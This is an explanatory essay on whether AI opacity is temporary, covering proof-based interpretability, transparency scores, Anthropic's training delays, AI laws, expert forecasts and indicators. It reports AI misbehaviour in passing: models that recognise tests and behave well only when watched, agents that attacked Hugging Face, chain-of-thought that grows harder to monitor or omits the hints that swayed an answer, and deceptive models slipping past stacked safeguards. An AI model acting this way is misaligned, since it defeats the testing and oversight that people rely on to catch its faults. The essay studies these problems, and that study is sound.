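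People can know that a result is true before they understand why. For a model, this would mean having a guarantee without an explanation. On 25 November, a 76,000-line version of a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis appeared, which the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed with computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This version was more than 200 times shorter than the first, which suggests that the first version's length came more from how the proof was found than from the theorem.

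But a shorter proof isn't necessarily one that people understand. The new version would still fill about 1,500 pages, and removing repetition or citing existing results can shorten a formal proof without making its main idea clearer. The chess study suggests a better test. Mathematicians understand the proof if they can use its ideas on a different problem or predict which variations of the theorem would fail. Likewise, shortening an explanation of an AI model from a circuit of 10,000 connections to one of 50 helps only if people can then predict something they couldn't before.

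### Guarantees without a full explanation

Some researchers try to prove properties of networks directly. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) look for circuits whose outputs provably match the whole network's, to within a set tolerance, across a continuous range of inputs. They feed the same input to the network and a copy of the circuit, and a program called a *verifier* calculates the largest possible difference between the two outputs over that range. They then remove parts of the circuit one at a time, as long as the verifier can still certify the match.

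Hadad and colleagues tried this on small image-recognition networks, allowing slight changes to each image. Circuits found by the usual method, which tests sample inputs, held up across the whole range of changes only 9.5% to 46.5% of the time, depending on the task. The certified circuits always held up and were only slightly larger, averaging 19 components instead of 16 for the CIFAR-10 photographs. But certifying a circuit took three to 50 minutes on average, while the usual method took less than a second. They say that verifiers are still too limited for the most advanced models.

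*Compact proofs* use an explanation of how a model works to prove something about its performance with less computation. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to pick the largest of a few numbers. Four numbers from 0 to 63 give 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so a computer can prove how accurate the model is by trying them all. Trying every input is impossible for a language model. The researchers therefore looked for shorter proofs based on how the model works, and compared 102 ways of constructing them on 151 trained models.

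Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and when the researchers understood it more accurately, they could guarantee a higher accuracy for the model. This makes proof length a measure of how well people understand a model, which the field needs. The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern. A proof has to allow for the worst case at each step, so these errors add up even if they would normally cancel out, and in a deep network they could make the guarantee worthless.

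The Alignment Research Center, where Jacob Hilton works, hopes to avoid this with *heuristic arguments*, which give a reasoned estimate instead of a proof. Researchers start by assuming that quantities are independent unless they know a reason why they aren't. Suppose a model does something dangerous only when two internal signals are both high, and each is high on one input in 1,000. The first estimate is that both are high on one input in a million, which would be hard to measure by testing. If someone discovers that the same feature drives both signals, the estimate rises to as much as one in 1,000. Such an argument can be wrong, but researchers no longer have to assume that errors without a pattern add up in the worst possible way.

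In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Hilton tested ways of estimating the probability of very rare outputs in transformers with one to four layers. Extrapolating from the model's activations worked better than ordinary sampling, but searching for inputs likely to trigger the output worked better still. Full explanations have been harder to get. In early 2026, Hilton reported that the largest model the centre's researchers fully understood had 32 parameters, though they had made some progress on one with 432.

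*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes borrowing renormalisation from physics. Physicists use it to replace fine detail with averages, step by step, while keeping track of which quantities still affect the large-scale result. It helps explain why temperature and pressure are enough to describe water. For a neural network, the aim is to describe the important features and put an upper bound on how much the discarded details could change the output.

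This is the most direct attempt to find a network's equivalent of temperature, but so far it is a research agenda and offers no guarantee for any large model. Physicists usually know what counts as fine detail because they can separate small distances from large ones. Greenspan and colleagues list several possible equivalents of distance for networks, such as the length of a stretch of text or the amount of noise in an image generator, but don't yet know which one or which combination is right.

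All these methods are far from working on a frontier model, but AI could change that quickly. An AI that could help prove the Riemann hypothesis might also help prove things about networks, and such a proof would hold even if nobody could read it. Deciding what to prove may be harder, because "does not deceive its users" has no exact definition, unlike "returns the largest of four numbers".

Developers can sometimes prove things about an agent's surroundings rather than about the model itself. Cheng recommends relying less on a model's good intentions and more on limits to what it can do, such as which files it can open. The program that enforces those limits is ordinary software with a precise job, so engineers can verify it with existing methods even if the model is opaque.

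## Access, release pace and the demand for explanations

Even if research overcame all of these limits and a developer could explain any model it built, a hospital that used one to sort patients might still not know why the model ranked one patient ahead of another. The hospital would need access to the model or to the developer's findings about it. Someone would also have to study each new version before the next one replaced it, and someone would have to pay for that work.

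### Who can look inside

Most interpretability methods need access to a model's weights and activations (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, 2026). Customers of a closed model can only send text and get text back, so outside researchers can use these methods only on models with public weights. The strongest models, which cause the most concern, are mostly closed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September the top four models on the Artificial Analysis index were closed and the next four were open. Open models reached a given level of capability about four months after closed ones.

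An outsider's lag therefore can't be much shorter than four months, even with a method that works instantly. Anthropic's lag with Claude Opus 4.6 was about two months. A hospital can't learn from a study of an open model why the closed model it pays for made a particular choice.

Even access to a model's weights may not be enough to explain its behavior, because the cause can lie in the training data. Anthropic explained its model's Russian replies by finding badly translated examples in the training data. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases, and none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

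The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 pieces of information they could disclose, such as a model's size or where its training data came from:

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers collected what was public |
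| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports, and researchers collected the rest |

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, conclude that the transparency gains of 2024 have reversed. The average scores probably exaggerate both the rise and the fall. Much of the rise in 2024 came from companies disclosing new information in the reports they submitted. For 2025, the researchers revised the list of 100 items, made several of them stricter and scored a different set of companies. But seven of the nine companies that appeared in both editions scored lower, OpenAI by 14 points and Meta by 29. Some had stopped disclosing information they used to share. AI21 Labs, for example, no longer reported how much compute it had used for training.

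Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave Amazon, Google, OpenAI and three other companies zero for disclosing information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Without such information, outsiders had only OpenAI's word for how much GPT-6 Astra computes between tokens. But a company can score well without anyone understanding its models. IBM scored 95 by disclosing a great deal about how it builds and distributes its models, which doesn't explain what they have learned.

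A few outsiders now get much more access. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

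Evaluators inside the company help the public only as far as they can report what they see. Anthropic redacted key evidence from METR's October assessment. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure. A model could become fairly clear to its developer and a few evaluators but stay opaque to its users.

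### Time, people and money

Anyone with access to a model must finish studying it before it is out of date, and a record score may last only seven or eight weeks. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026).

Developers rarely publish how long an internal audit takes, but Anthropic's studies of its own models give some idea. Its targeted study of Claude Opus 4.6 was ready on release day, while its broader study of Claude 3.5 Haiku came out five months after the model. A developer can therefore investigate a few specific concerns about each model by its release, but probably not much more.

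The field is also small. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people worked full time on the pragmatic approach, which starts from concrete safety problems. In 2025, organisations whose safety work was mainly interpretability had very roughly 120 full-time staff, about a third of them at Anthropic. That excludes the teams at Google DeepMind and OpenAI and many university researchers, so the real number could easily be twice as high. Staff in technical AI safety as a whole had been growing by about 21% a year, doubling roughly every three and a half years. At that rate, hiring alone would be too slow to keep up with AI capability, so the field would also need the productivity gains that AI agents can give each researcher.

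Spending on capability is far larger than spending on interpretability. Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its stock market listing shows compute commitments of roughly $800 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Goodfire, one of the best-funded companies devoted to interpretability, had raised about $200 million by February 2026, or one four-thousandth as much. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's commitments also cover serving customers, and its own interpretability team uses some of the compute.

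A better comparison would show how each developer divides its compute between making models more capable and understanding them. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and have an independent auditor check the figures. Their sample disclosure uses illustrative figures of 64% of compute for capability research and 4% for all other research.

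### Slowing capability instead

If work on explaining AI systems can't speed up enough, developers could slow the growth of capability. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, warns that capability may accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing capability growth. Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well.

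On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out the steps Anthropic would take on its own. The company has delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay is mainly meant to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment (how well its goals match what its developers intend). No incident prompted it, according to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes later models more capable.

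The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says this is probably slightly too low. The estimate is small because the delay holds up one training run while the company's other research continues, and the later run can use what researchers learn in the meantime. Other companies also don't have to wait, and the lag depends on the best model anywhere.

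The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept it up, because it applies to every new frontier model. The group's estimates are medians with wide uncertainty:

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei proposes as law | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

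In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) find similar delays to the arrival of superintelligence, 37 days for the shorter wait and 126 days for a 60-day wait. They used the same group's model, so the agreement isn't independent evidence. The delays are limited because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

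A wait affects understanding's ability to catch up by changing the ratio u/c. Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 4.6 after ten weeks. If the wait stretched every such cycle to twelve weeks, which is more than it really would, capability would advance at five-sixths of its former rate. If understanding had been advancing half as fast as capability, it would now advance 60% as fast, and the lag would still grow by 0.4 years every year instead of 0.5.

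The wording of the promise may help more than its length. As quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), it covers only research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Anthropic could therefore use a new model for interpretability research from the first day, two weeks before using it to speed up capabilities research. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, notes that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

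Häggström thinks all this is hopelessly inadequate and that developers need to stop. Lifland also wants a pause, followed by negotiations with China. A less drastic option is to cap the share of compute for capability research at 15% from January 2027. Larsen and Dean estimate that this would delay the intelligence explosion, the runaway stage of AI improving AI, by a year. The cap is the only one of these proposals with an estimate that reaches the low end of Amodei's year or two.

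Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Mowshowitz interprets the October filing to mean that Anthropic believes it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. A company that believes this has little time to wait for explanations of how its models work unless its rivals wait too.

### What the law requires

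A government could make every developer wait, or require explanations before a model goes on sale. The main laws on advanced AI mostly require developers to test, report and publish:

| Law | Applies from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 | Document and test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |
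| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the New York rules, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, covers the Illinois audits. A developer could apparently comply with all four sets of rules while admitting that it doesn't know why its model behaves as it does.

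Article 86 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a duty to explain. If a bank refuses someone a loan because of an AI credit score, that person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The bank has to provide it, not the company that built the model. The bank might say that the score was decisive and that late payments had lowered it. It doesn't have to say how the network turned late payments into a score, and if the network is opaque, the bank may not know whether late payments really lowered the score.

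The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. But the right covers only decisions based on certain "high-risk" systems, and the EU has agreed to postpone the main rules for those systems to December 2027. It is unclear how much use anyone can make of the right before then. Article 13, one of the postponed rules, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. Good instructions and a list of known weaknesses might satisfy this requirement.

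Courts may require companies to give meaningful explanations of automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that data protection law entitled the customer to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula would not suffice. A large neural network's weights amount to such a formula, so disclosing them would not suffice either.

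Lawmakers have a good reason not to require a full explanation of every frontier model yet, because companies would have to withdraw their models or submit convincing stories that nobody could check. Amodei writes that the risk of losing control depends partly on "how well we can look inside" a model. But the essay's five principles for legislation cover risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and the pace of development, not explanations. Explanations might still be used as evidence for a risk assessment.

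Lawsuits could also create some demand for explanations. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) quotes Amodei as wanting companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. A company that can show what went wrong inside its model may find it easier to defend itself. But the injured person usually has to prove fault, which is harder when nobody can explain the model, so some companies might be better off not understanding their own models.

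### Whether reliability is enough

People may be able to trust a model without knowing how it works. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended a version of this view in 2018, in reply to Humphreys's worry about opaque computer simulations. They argue that people can be justified in trusting the results of an opaque process if it is reliable, meaning that it gives correct results most of the time. The grounds for calling it reliable include tests against known answers, agreement between different methods, a record of past successes and failures, and expert judgement.

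Advait Sarkar, a Microsoft researcher, applied a similar thought to AI in 2022. Sarkar wrote that explanations may never catch up with growing models, but that this matters less than it seems because models can be useful without correct explanations. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll had gone further in 2018, calling it a "fallacy of inscrutability" to treat software as beyond understanding. Kroll thinks that people can always examine a system's purpose, design, inputs and outputs, and that focusing on its inner workings distracts from who has power over it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also works on the transparency index, favour familiar engineering safeguards such as monitoring, fail-safes and limited permissions, none of which requires tracing a model's internal circuits.

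The case is strong for narrow and repetitive work. If a model reads 3,000 randomly chosen invoices without a mistake, people can be 95% confident that it gets fewer than one in 1,000 wrong, even if they don't know how it reads them. But the figure holds only for invoices like the ones in the test. If a supplier changes its layout, or the developer replaces the model, the 3,000 successes are much weaker evidence.

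Durán and Formanek's argument relies partly on an advantage that simulations have over language models. A weather simulation's equations come from known physics, which gives some reason to expect its results to hold in untested conditions. Users of a language model have no such theory, so they depend much more on its track record.

A model's test record can mislead if the model recognises tests. Descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations suggested that it did so in about a quarter of runs on one coding benchmark. An agent that misbehaves in one out of 100 real tasks has almost no chance of getting through 1,000 tests without being caught if it can't tell tests from real tasks. But if it recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only 100 tests are informative, and the chance of a clean record rises to 37%. Running more tests helps unless the agent learns to recognise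 all of them.

Someone who favours reliability over explanation can reply that companies should count failures in real use, where there is no test for the agent to recognise. This works well for errors that people notice and can recover from, such as a misread invoice, but poorly for failures that the agent hides or that could do great damage the first time.

### How dependence could weaken the demand

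The more reliable a model becomes, the less its customers may care why it works. At first, doctors at a hospital check the model's ranking of patients against their own and want reasons when the two differ. If the model is usually right, they stop asking. After some years, few of the staff have ever ranked patients without it. The hospital could once have refused to use a model that nobody could explain, but by now it would struggle to stop using it.

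So far there is only indirect evidence for this conjecture about people and institutions. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve transparency on many of the topics where companies disclose least. But companies that sell mainly to other businesses are much more open than the rest, and they score about five times as many points on average for openness about how they build their models, according to Stanford CRFM. Perhaps business customers ask harder questions and get answers, though the most open of these companies don't make the most capable models.

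Developers' own demand for explanations is also uncertain. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that prompting or further training often changes a model's behaviour better than interpretability methods do, so a developer may retrain a misbehaving model without finding out what was wrong. They argue, however, that retraining is expensive and can cause new problems, and that some faults, such as made-up facts, persist as models grow. An explanation that fixed one of those faults would be worth money. They also criticise their own field for giving researchers little reason to look for such uses. Journals and conferences accept papers that offer only a new method, and reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering".

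Serious failures can revive the demand for explanations. Amodei called for a slowdown because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and because AI was improving AI so quickly. People wanted an explanation of the attack, and the agents' written reasoning helped provide one. Hidden failures don't create this demand, and people are more likely to miss failures once they have stopped checking.

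## Forecasts made so far

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. People most need interpretability tools when a model has a hidden failure.

In the same essay, Amodei says he would "bet strongly" on a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years (between 2030 and 2035). He means a check-up that would probably find a wide range of faults in even very advanced models, including a tendency to deceive or seek power.

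The two descriptions are similar, but one is a goal and the other is a bet. A company can set a goal even if it will probably miss it. Amodei bet only on the later date, assuming interpretability kept improving as it had been.

Neither statement requires anyone to explain a whole network. A doctor can find a tumour on a scan without knowing how the brain produces speech, and a tool might detect that a model tends to deceive people without tracing how it does so. Such a warning would help people predict the model's behaviour, so both statements are closest to the standard of prediction.

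It is unclear what would count as meeting the goal. Suppose researchers plant 100 faults in test models. One tool finds the same 60 almost every time, while another has a 60% chance of finding any given fault. Each finds about 60 faults per run, but only the first reliably detects most of the 100. Neither result shows how well the tools would detect kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant.

Anthropic has less than four weeks left if "by 2027" means before the year begins, and almost 13 months if it means by the end of 2027. Its published results fall well short of the goal. In its auditing game, an AI agent that had natural language autoencoders but no access to training data found the planted motive at most 15% of the time. Anthropic's tools have found real faults, such as the one behind Claude's Russian replies, but nobody knows how many they missed. The company may have better tools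 that it hasn't published.

In 2025, Amodei hoped export controls on chips would gain one or two years, which he thought could determine whether an AI MRI worked when it was needed. In September 2026, he called for a similar delay. That call also concerned other dangers, so it doesn't show how far interpretability had progressed, but he would have had less reason to make it if Anthropic had been about to solve the problem.

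In his 2025 essay, Amodei warned that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. If they did, and the interpretability "MRI" took until 2030 to 2035, people would rely on them for roughly three to nine years without it. The gap would be shorter if the systems arrived later. If they were on track for 2026 or 2027, a delay of one or two years would not close the gap unless interpretability also sped up.

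### Goodfire's prediction for 2028

Eric Ho, who runs Goodfire, made a bolder prediction soon after Amodei's essay appeared. In an interview published by Sequoia Capital, a host asked whether people would ever confidently understand the features, circuits and weights of a neural network, and if so, when. Ho replied that "in 2028 we're gonna figure it all out". The host paraphrased this as a claim that people will "fully decode" networks by then.

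Ho gave several reasons for optimism. Researchers have far better access to a network than neuroscientists have to a brain. They can also measure how much of a network their explanations reconstruct, and try to increase it. Goodfire had already applied sparse autoencoders to DeepSeek's R1, which has 671 billion parameters. One host compared the work to Sisyphus's, because models keep growing more complex. Ho replied that better models also write better explanations.

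Some of this reasoning now looks weaker, since reconstruction scores can rise while explanations become garbled, and better models also help build their successors faster. However, Ho also said that the answer might not consist of features and circuits at all, and that researchers might have to rethink what a network's basic units are. Goodfire's return to neurons in October 2026 attempts this. It has produced good descriptions of single neurons, but researchers are still far from knowing how neurons combine to produce an answer. Ho has about 13 months until 2028 begins and 25 until it ends.

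Ho's account of what Goodfire wants to build is easier to check than "figure it all out". If Goodfire succeeds, people could ask a model why it gave a response and get a faithful explanation. Developers would know how each piece of training data affects what a model learns, and could remove a harmful behaviour without side effects. By this standard too, most of the work remains. Anthropic has traced one fault back to its training data, but only after the fault had appeared.

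### What Nanda no longer expects

Introducing his July 2025 interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, the podcast host Rob Wiblin reported that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability is "probably dead". Nanda sees no way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking before competition pushes companies to deploy human-level or superhuman ones.

Nanda predicts that understanding will not have caught up by the time capability reaches a certain level. Because the forecast is tied to that level rather than to a year, either faster research or slower progress in capability could prove it wrong.

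Nanda still expects interpretability to be useful, and would consider it "incredibly helpful" to find deceptive AI with even medium reliability. Wiblin objects that the deception could be in a part of the model that people still don't understand. Nanda's answer is to combine several safeguards. If three safeguards each miss one deceptive model in five and fail independently, all three will miss only one in 125. But a model that recognises when it is being tested might get past several safeguards that way, so the real share missed could be much higher.

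One of Nanda's examples shows how easily researchers can think they have understood something. David Bau's group edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The new fact seemed to have replaced the old one, since the model gave directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower. Later work suggested that the edit had drowned out the old fact rather than replaced it. If someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answered "Rome". A prediction that people will understand networks by a certain year is hard to judge because an explanation can look complete until somebody finds a case it gets wrong.

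Nanda's forecast has held up so far, since nobody has published a deep and reliable account of a frontier model. This is only weak support, because Amodei and Ho didn't expect such an account by now either. Nanda also warned that chain of thought was convenient but "very fragile", and this warning has had a clearer test. Fourteen months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor than its predecessors. The decline also weakens Nanda's approach, which starts with simple methods such as reading what a model has written.

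### What AI researchers expected of 2028

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. In autumn 2023, they asked 912 of them whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to "know the true reasons for systems making a particular choice". This meant the AI would correctly explain its internal decision-making in a way people could understand, whether or not the decision was right.

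The published version of the study, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), gives the answers:

| Answer | Probability | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 26% |
| Unlikely | 10–40% | 35% |
| Even odds | 40–60% | 20% |
| Likely | 60–90% | 15% |
| Very likely | over 90% | 5% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. Taking the midpoint of each range gives an average probability of about 36%, so the group thought such explanations unlikely but quite possible.

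The question's standard is demanding because it concerns users, not just developers. When a hint changes their answer, today's models often leave it out of their written reasoning. Unless that changes soon, the majority will probably be right.

The survey also asked whether at least some state-of-the-art systems in 2043 could "be trusted to accurately explain their actions", and the median answer was an even chance. That is only modestly more optimistic than the forecast for 2028, although the question covered a date 15 years later and required only some systems to meet the standard, not typical ones. About 69% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that some systems in 2043 would frequently surprise people.

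One reason not to rely heavily on these figures is that only 15% of the people invited took part. Another is that wording had a large effect on some of the other forecasts. The estimated chance that machines would outperform people at every task reached 50% after 17 years with one wording of the question and after 34 years with another.

Respondents also greatly underestimated how fast capability would grow. Their combined forecast was 27 years until AI could solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. Alpöge proved one of those, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude three years after the survey. Respondents may therefore have had much weaker systems in mind when answering the question about 2028. Stronger systems leave more to explain but may also be better at explaining, so it isn't obvious which way to correct the 2028 forecast.

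AI Impacts, which ran the survey, questioned another 1,580 researchers in 2024. Its announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes the outlook as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". People who expect advanced AI sooner don't necessarily expect to understand it sooner.

### Three milestones in losing understanding

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They asked what would show that AI was greatly accelerating AI research. One research scientist at a frontier company described three milestones, without giving dates:

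- People can't understand how the model works at all.
- The model no longer uses a chain of thought, so there is no readable reasoning even if people understand how the model works.
- The model achieves things that people can't comprehend even when it tries its best to explain, much as a ten-year-old couldn't understand how a language model works.

AI has not reached the first milestone, since researchers can describe many features and trace some behaviours. But they have never fully explained a large language model, so by that standard they had no understanding to lose.

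No leading developer is known to have reached the second milestone by moving extended reasoning out of text. But GPT-6 Astra can do much more maths without writing out its working than earlier models. The scientist expected the automation of AI research to be gradual, and the loss of readable reasoning may be gradual too.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis comes closest to the third, but mathematicians have had only two weeks to study it, so it is too early to conclude that they can't understand it.

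In 17 of the 25 interviews, researchers raised the fear that AI would develop faster than people's ability to understand or control it. The interviews are a poor guide to opinion across the field, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and some of them had recommended others.

### What remains in dispute

Sorting the forecasts by the standard of understanding they come closest to removes much of the apparent disagreement:

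| Standard | Forecast | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe | Frontier-company scientist: a loss of all understanding would be a major milestone | none given | Not reached |
| Trace one choice | Grace and colleagues: users probably won't know a system's true reasons | 2028 | Likely to prove right |
| Trace a whole network | Ho: researchers will "figure it all out" | 2028 | Far off |
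| Predict | Amodei: Anthropic aims to detect most problems reliably | by 2027 | Not met in published tests |
| Predict, for very advanced models | Amodei: an "MRI for AI" | 2030–2035 | Open |
| Close to a guarantee | Nanda: no deep and reliable understanding in time | before companies deploy human-level AI | Not contradicted |

If a scan catches nine out of ten deceptive models in 2031, Amodei could reasonably claim he was right to predict an "MRI" for AI, and Nanda could reasonably claim he was right that we would lack a deep and reliable understanding of it. A bank's customer might still be unable to find out why a model had refused them a loan.

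Ho and Nanda disagree about the facts. Both stress that researchers have unusually complete access to neural networks, but Ho thinks this makes a full explanation possible within a few years, while Nanda thinks the remaining work will take too long. Who is right depends largely on whether researchers can find basic units that carry over from one model to the next, and whether AI can do most of the work of explaining them. Amodei and Nanda disagree less. Both want tools that detect dangerous models, but Amodei expects these tools to become more reliable than Nanda does.

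The two most optimistic forecasts come from companies that hope to make money from interpretability. Amodei wrote in his essay that Anthropic would try to use interpretability for a commercial advantage, especially in industries that value explanations. Ho, of Goodfire, admitted to being "very biased". Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, so the two forecasts are not fully independent.

Nanda also works for a company that sells AI, but this forecast does little to advertise its products, and Nanda thinks mechanistic interpretability is probably too popular compared with other alignment research. Both make a commercial motive less likely. However, Nanda has moved a research team away from an ambitious goal, and so has a motive to believe that the goal was out of reach.

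## Indicators that show which way things are moving

Measurements made before 2028 can help settle whether Ho or Nanda is closer to the truth, as long as a given result is much more likely if one of them is right than if the other is.

A fair comparison needs a fixed standard and a fixed date. Call opacity *temporary* if, by 2035, people can use a frontier model's internals to predict most of its serious faults before anyone has seen them. Call it *lasting* if they can't. That year is the end of Amodei's range for an "MRI for AI". These are ten indicators, with readings as of early December 2026:

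| Indicator | Latest reading | Would point to temporary opacity | Would point to lasting opacity | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a model's computation that features account for | At least 0.65 of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations | Frontier models run almost as well on rebuilt activations | Large losses persist in frontier models | Features can rebuild activations without making sense to people |
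| Share of prompts with a satisfactory trace | About a quarter, for Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 | Most prompts, including moments in long agent runs | No improvement as tasks get longer | Researchers choose the prompts and judge their own traces |
| Success and cost of blind audits on models with planted flaws | 12–15% success with the best new tool and no training data | Auditors cheaply find most flaws, including unfamiliar kinds | Success falls as models get better at hiding flaws | Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones |
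| Accuracy of advance predictions from internals | 3–5 percentage points better than predictions from answers alone, in small models | Large gains for frontier models in new situations | Little or no gain | Testers may choose predictable situations |
| Monitorability scores | "Substantial decrease" with GPT-6 Astra | Scores recover in more capable models | Scores fall with each generation | A model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning |
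| Task length without written reasoning | About 3 minutes for GPT-5.5, and about 40 for GPT-6 Astra on competition maths | Grows more slowly than task length with writing | Grows faster | Models may have seen the problems in training |
| Opaque serial depth of deployed models | Within a factor of two of GPT-4, according to OpenAI | Stays low, and outsiders confirm it | Leading developers deploy latent reasoning | Words can lose their usual meaning while depth stays the same |
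| Performance cost of inherently interpretable models | Steerling-8B scored about 11% below similar open models | Cost stays small at frontier scale | Cost grows with scale | Named concepts can carry hidden information |
| Outside access | Average transparency score of 41 out of 100 in 2025 | Independent researchers can routinely study weights and training data | Companies disclose less, or only in private | A company can disclose a lot without understanding its models |
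| Release decisions that interpretability findings changed | The best-known delays of 2026 had other causes | Companies hold back models because of findings that later prove right | Companies find worrying signs and release anyway | Companies choose what to publish, and decisions have several causes |

The prediction tests and blind audits deserve the most weight, because a wrong explanation usually fails them. The three indicators about written reasoning give early warning that people are losing one source of explanations, but they can't settle the question alone, since better tools for reading activations could replace the lost text.

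### Why a high score can mislead

Reconstruction scores are easy to calculate, but they don't measure whether anyone understands the features. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and colleagues released SAEBench, which grades sparse autoencoders on eight measures. They found that better scores on the usual measures didn't reliably lead to better results in practical uses. One design did slightly worse on the usual measures but was much better at separating concepts.

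A satisfying trace of a model's computation is weak evidence if the same researcher picks the prompt, writes the explanation and decides whether it is good enough, because a wrong explanation can easily survive. If the researcher writes down beforehand what the model will do, the model's behaviour can disprove the explanation. A blind audit can also expose a wrong explanation, because somebody else planted the flaw and knows the answer. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, that methods should find the same mechanism on every run, and that they should help to predict failures nobody has defined in advance.

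Some benchmarks test interpretability methods by changing the network instead of only reconstructing its activations. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compared methods on four tasks and five models. Half of the benchmark tests whether a method can find the components a model needs for a task. The other half tests whether it can find where the model represents a given concept, by altering the concept there and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Sparse autoencoder features were no better than ordinary neurons for locating concepts. The best method was trained on examples labelled with the concept, so it is less useful to someone who doesn't yet know what to look for.

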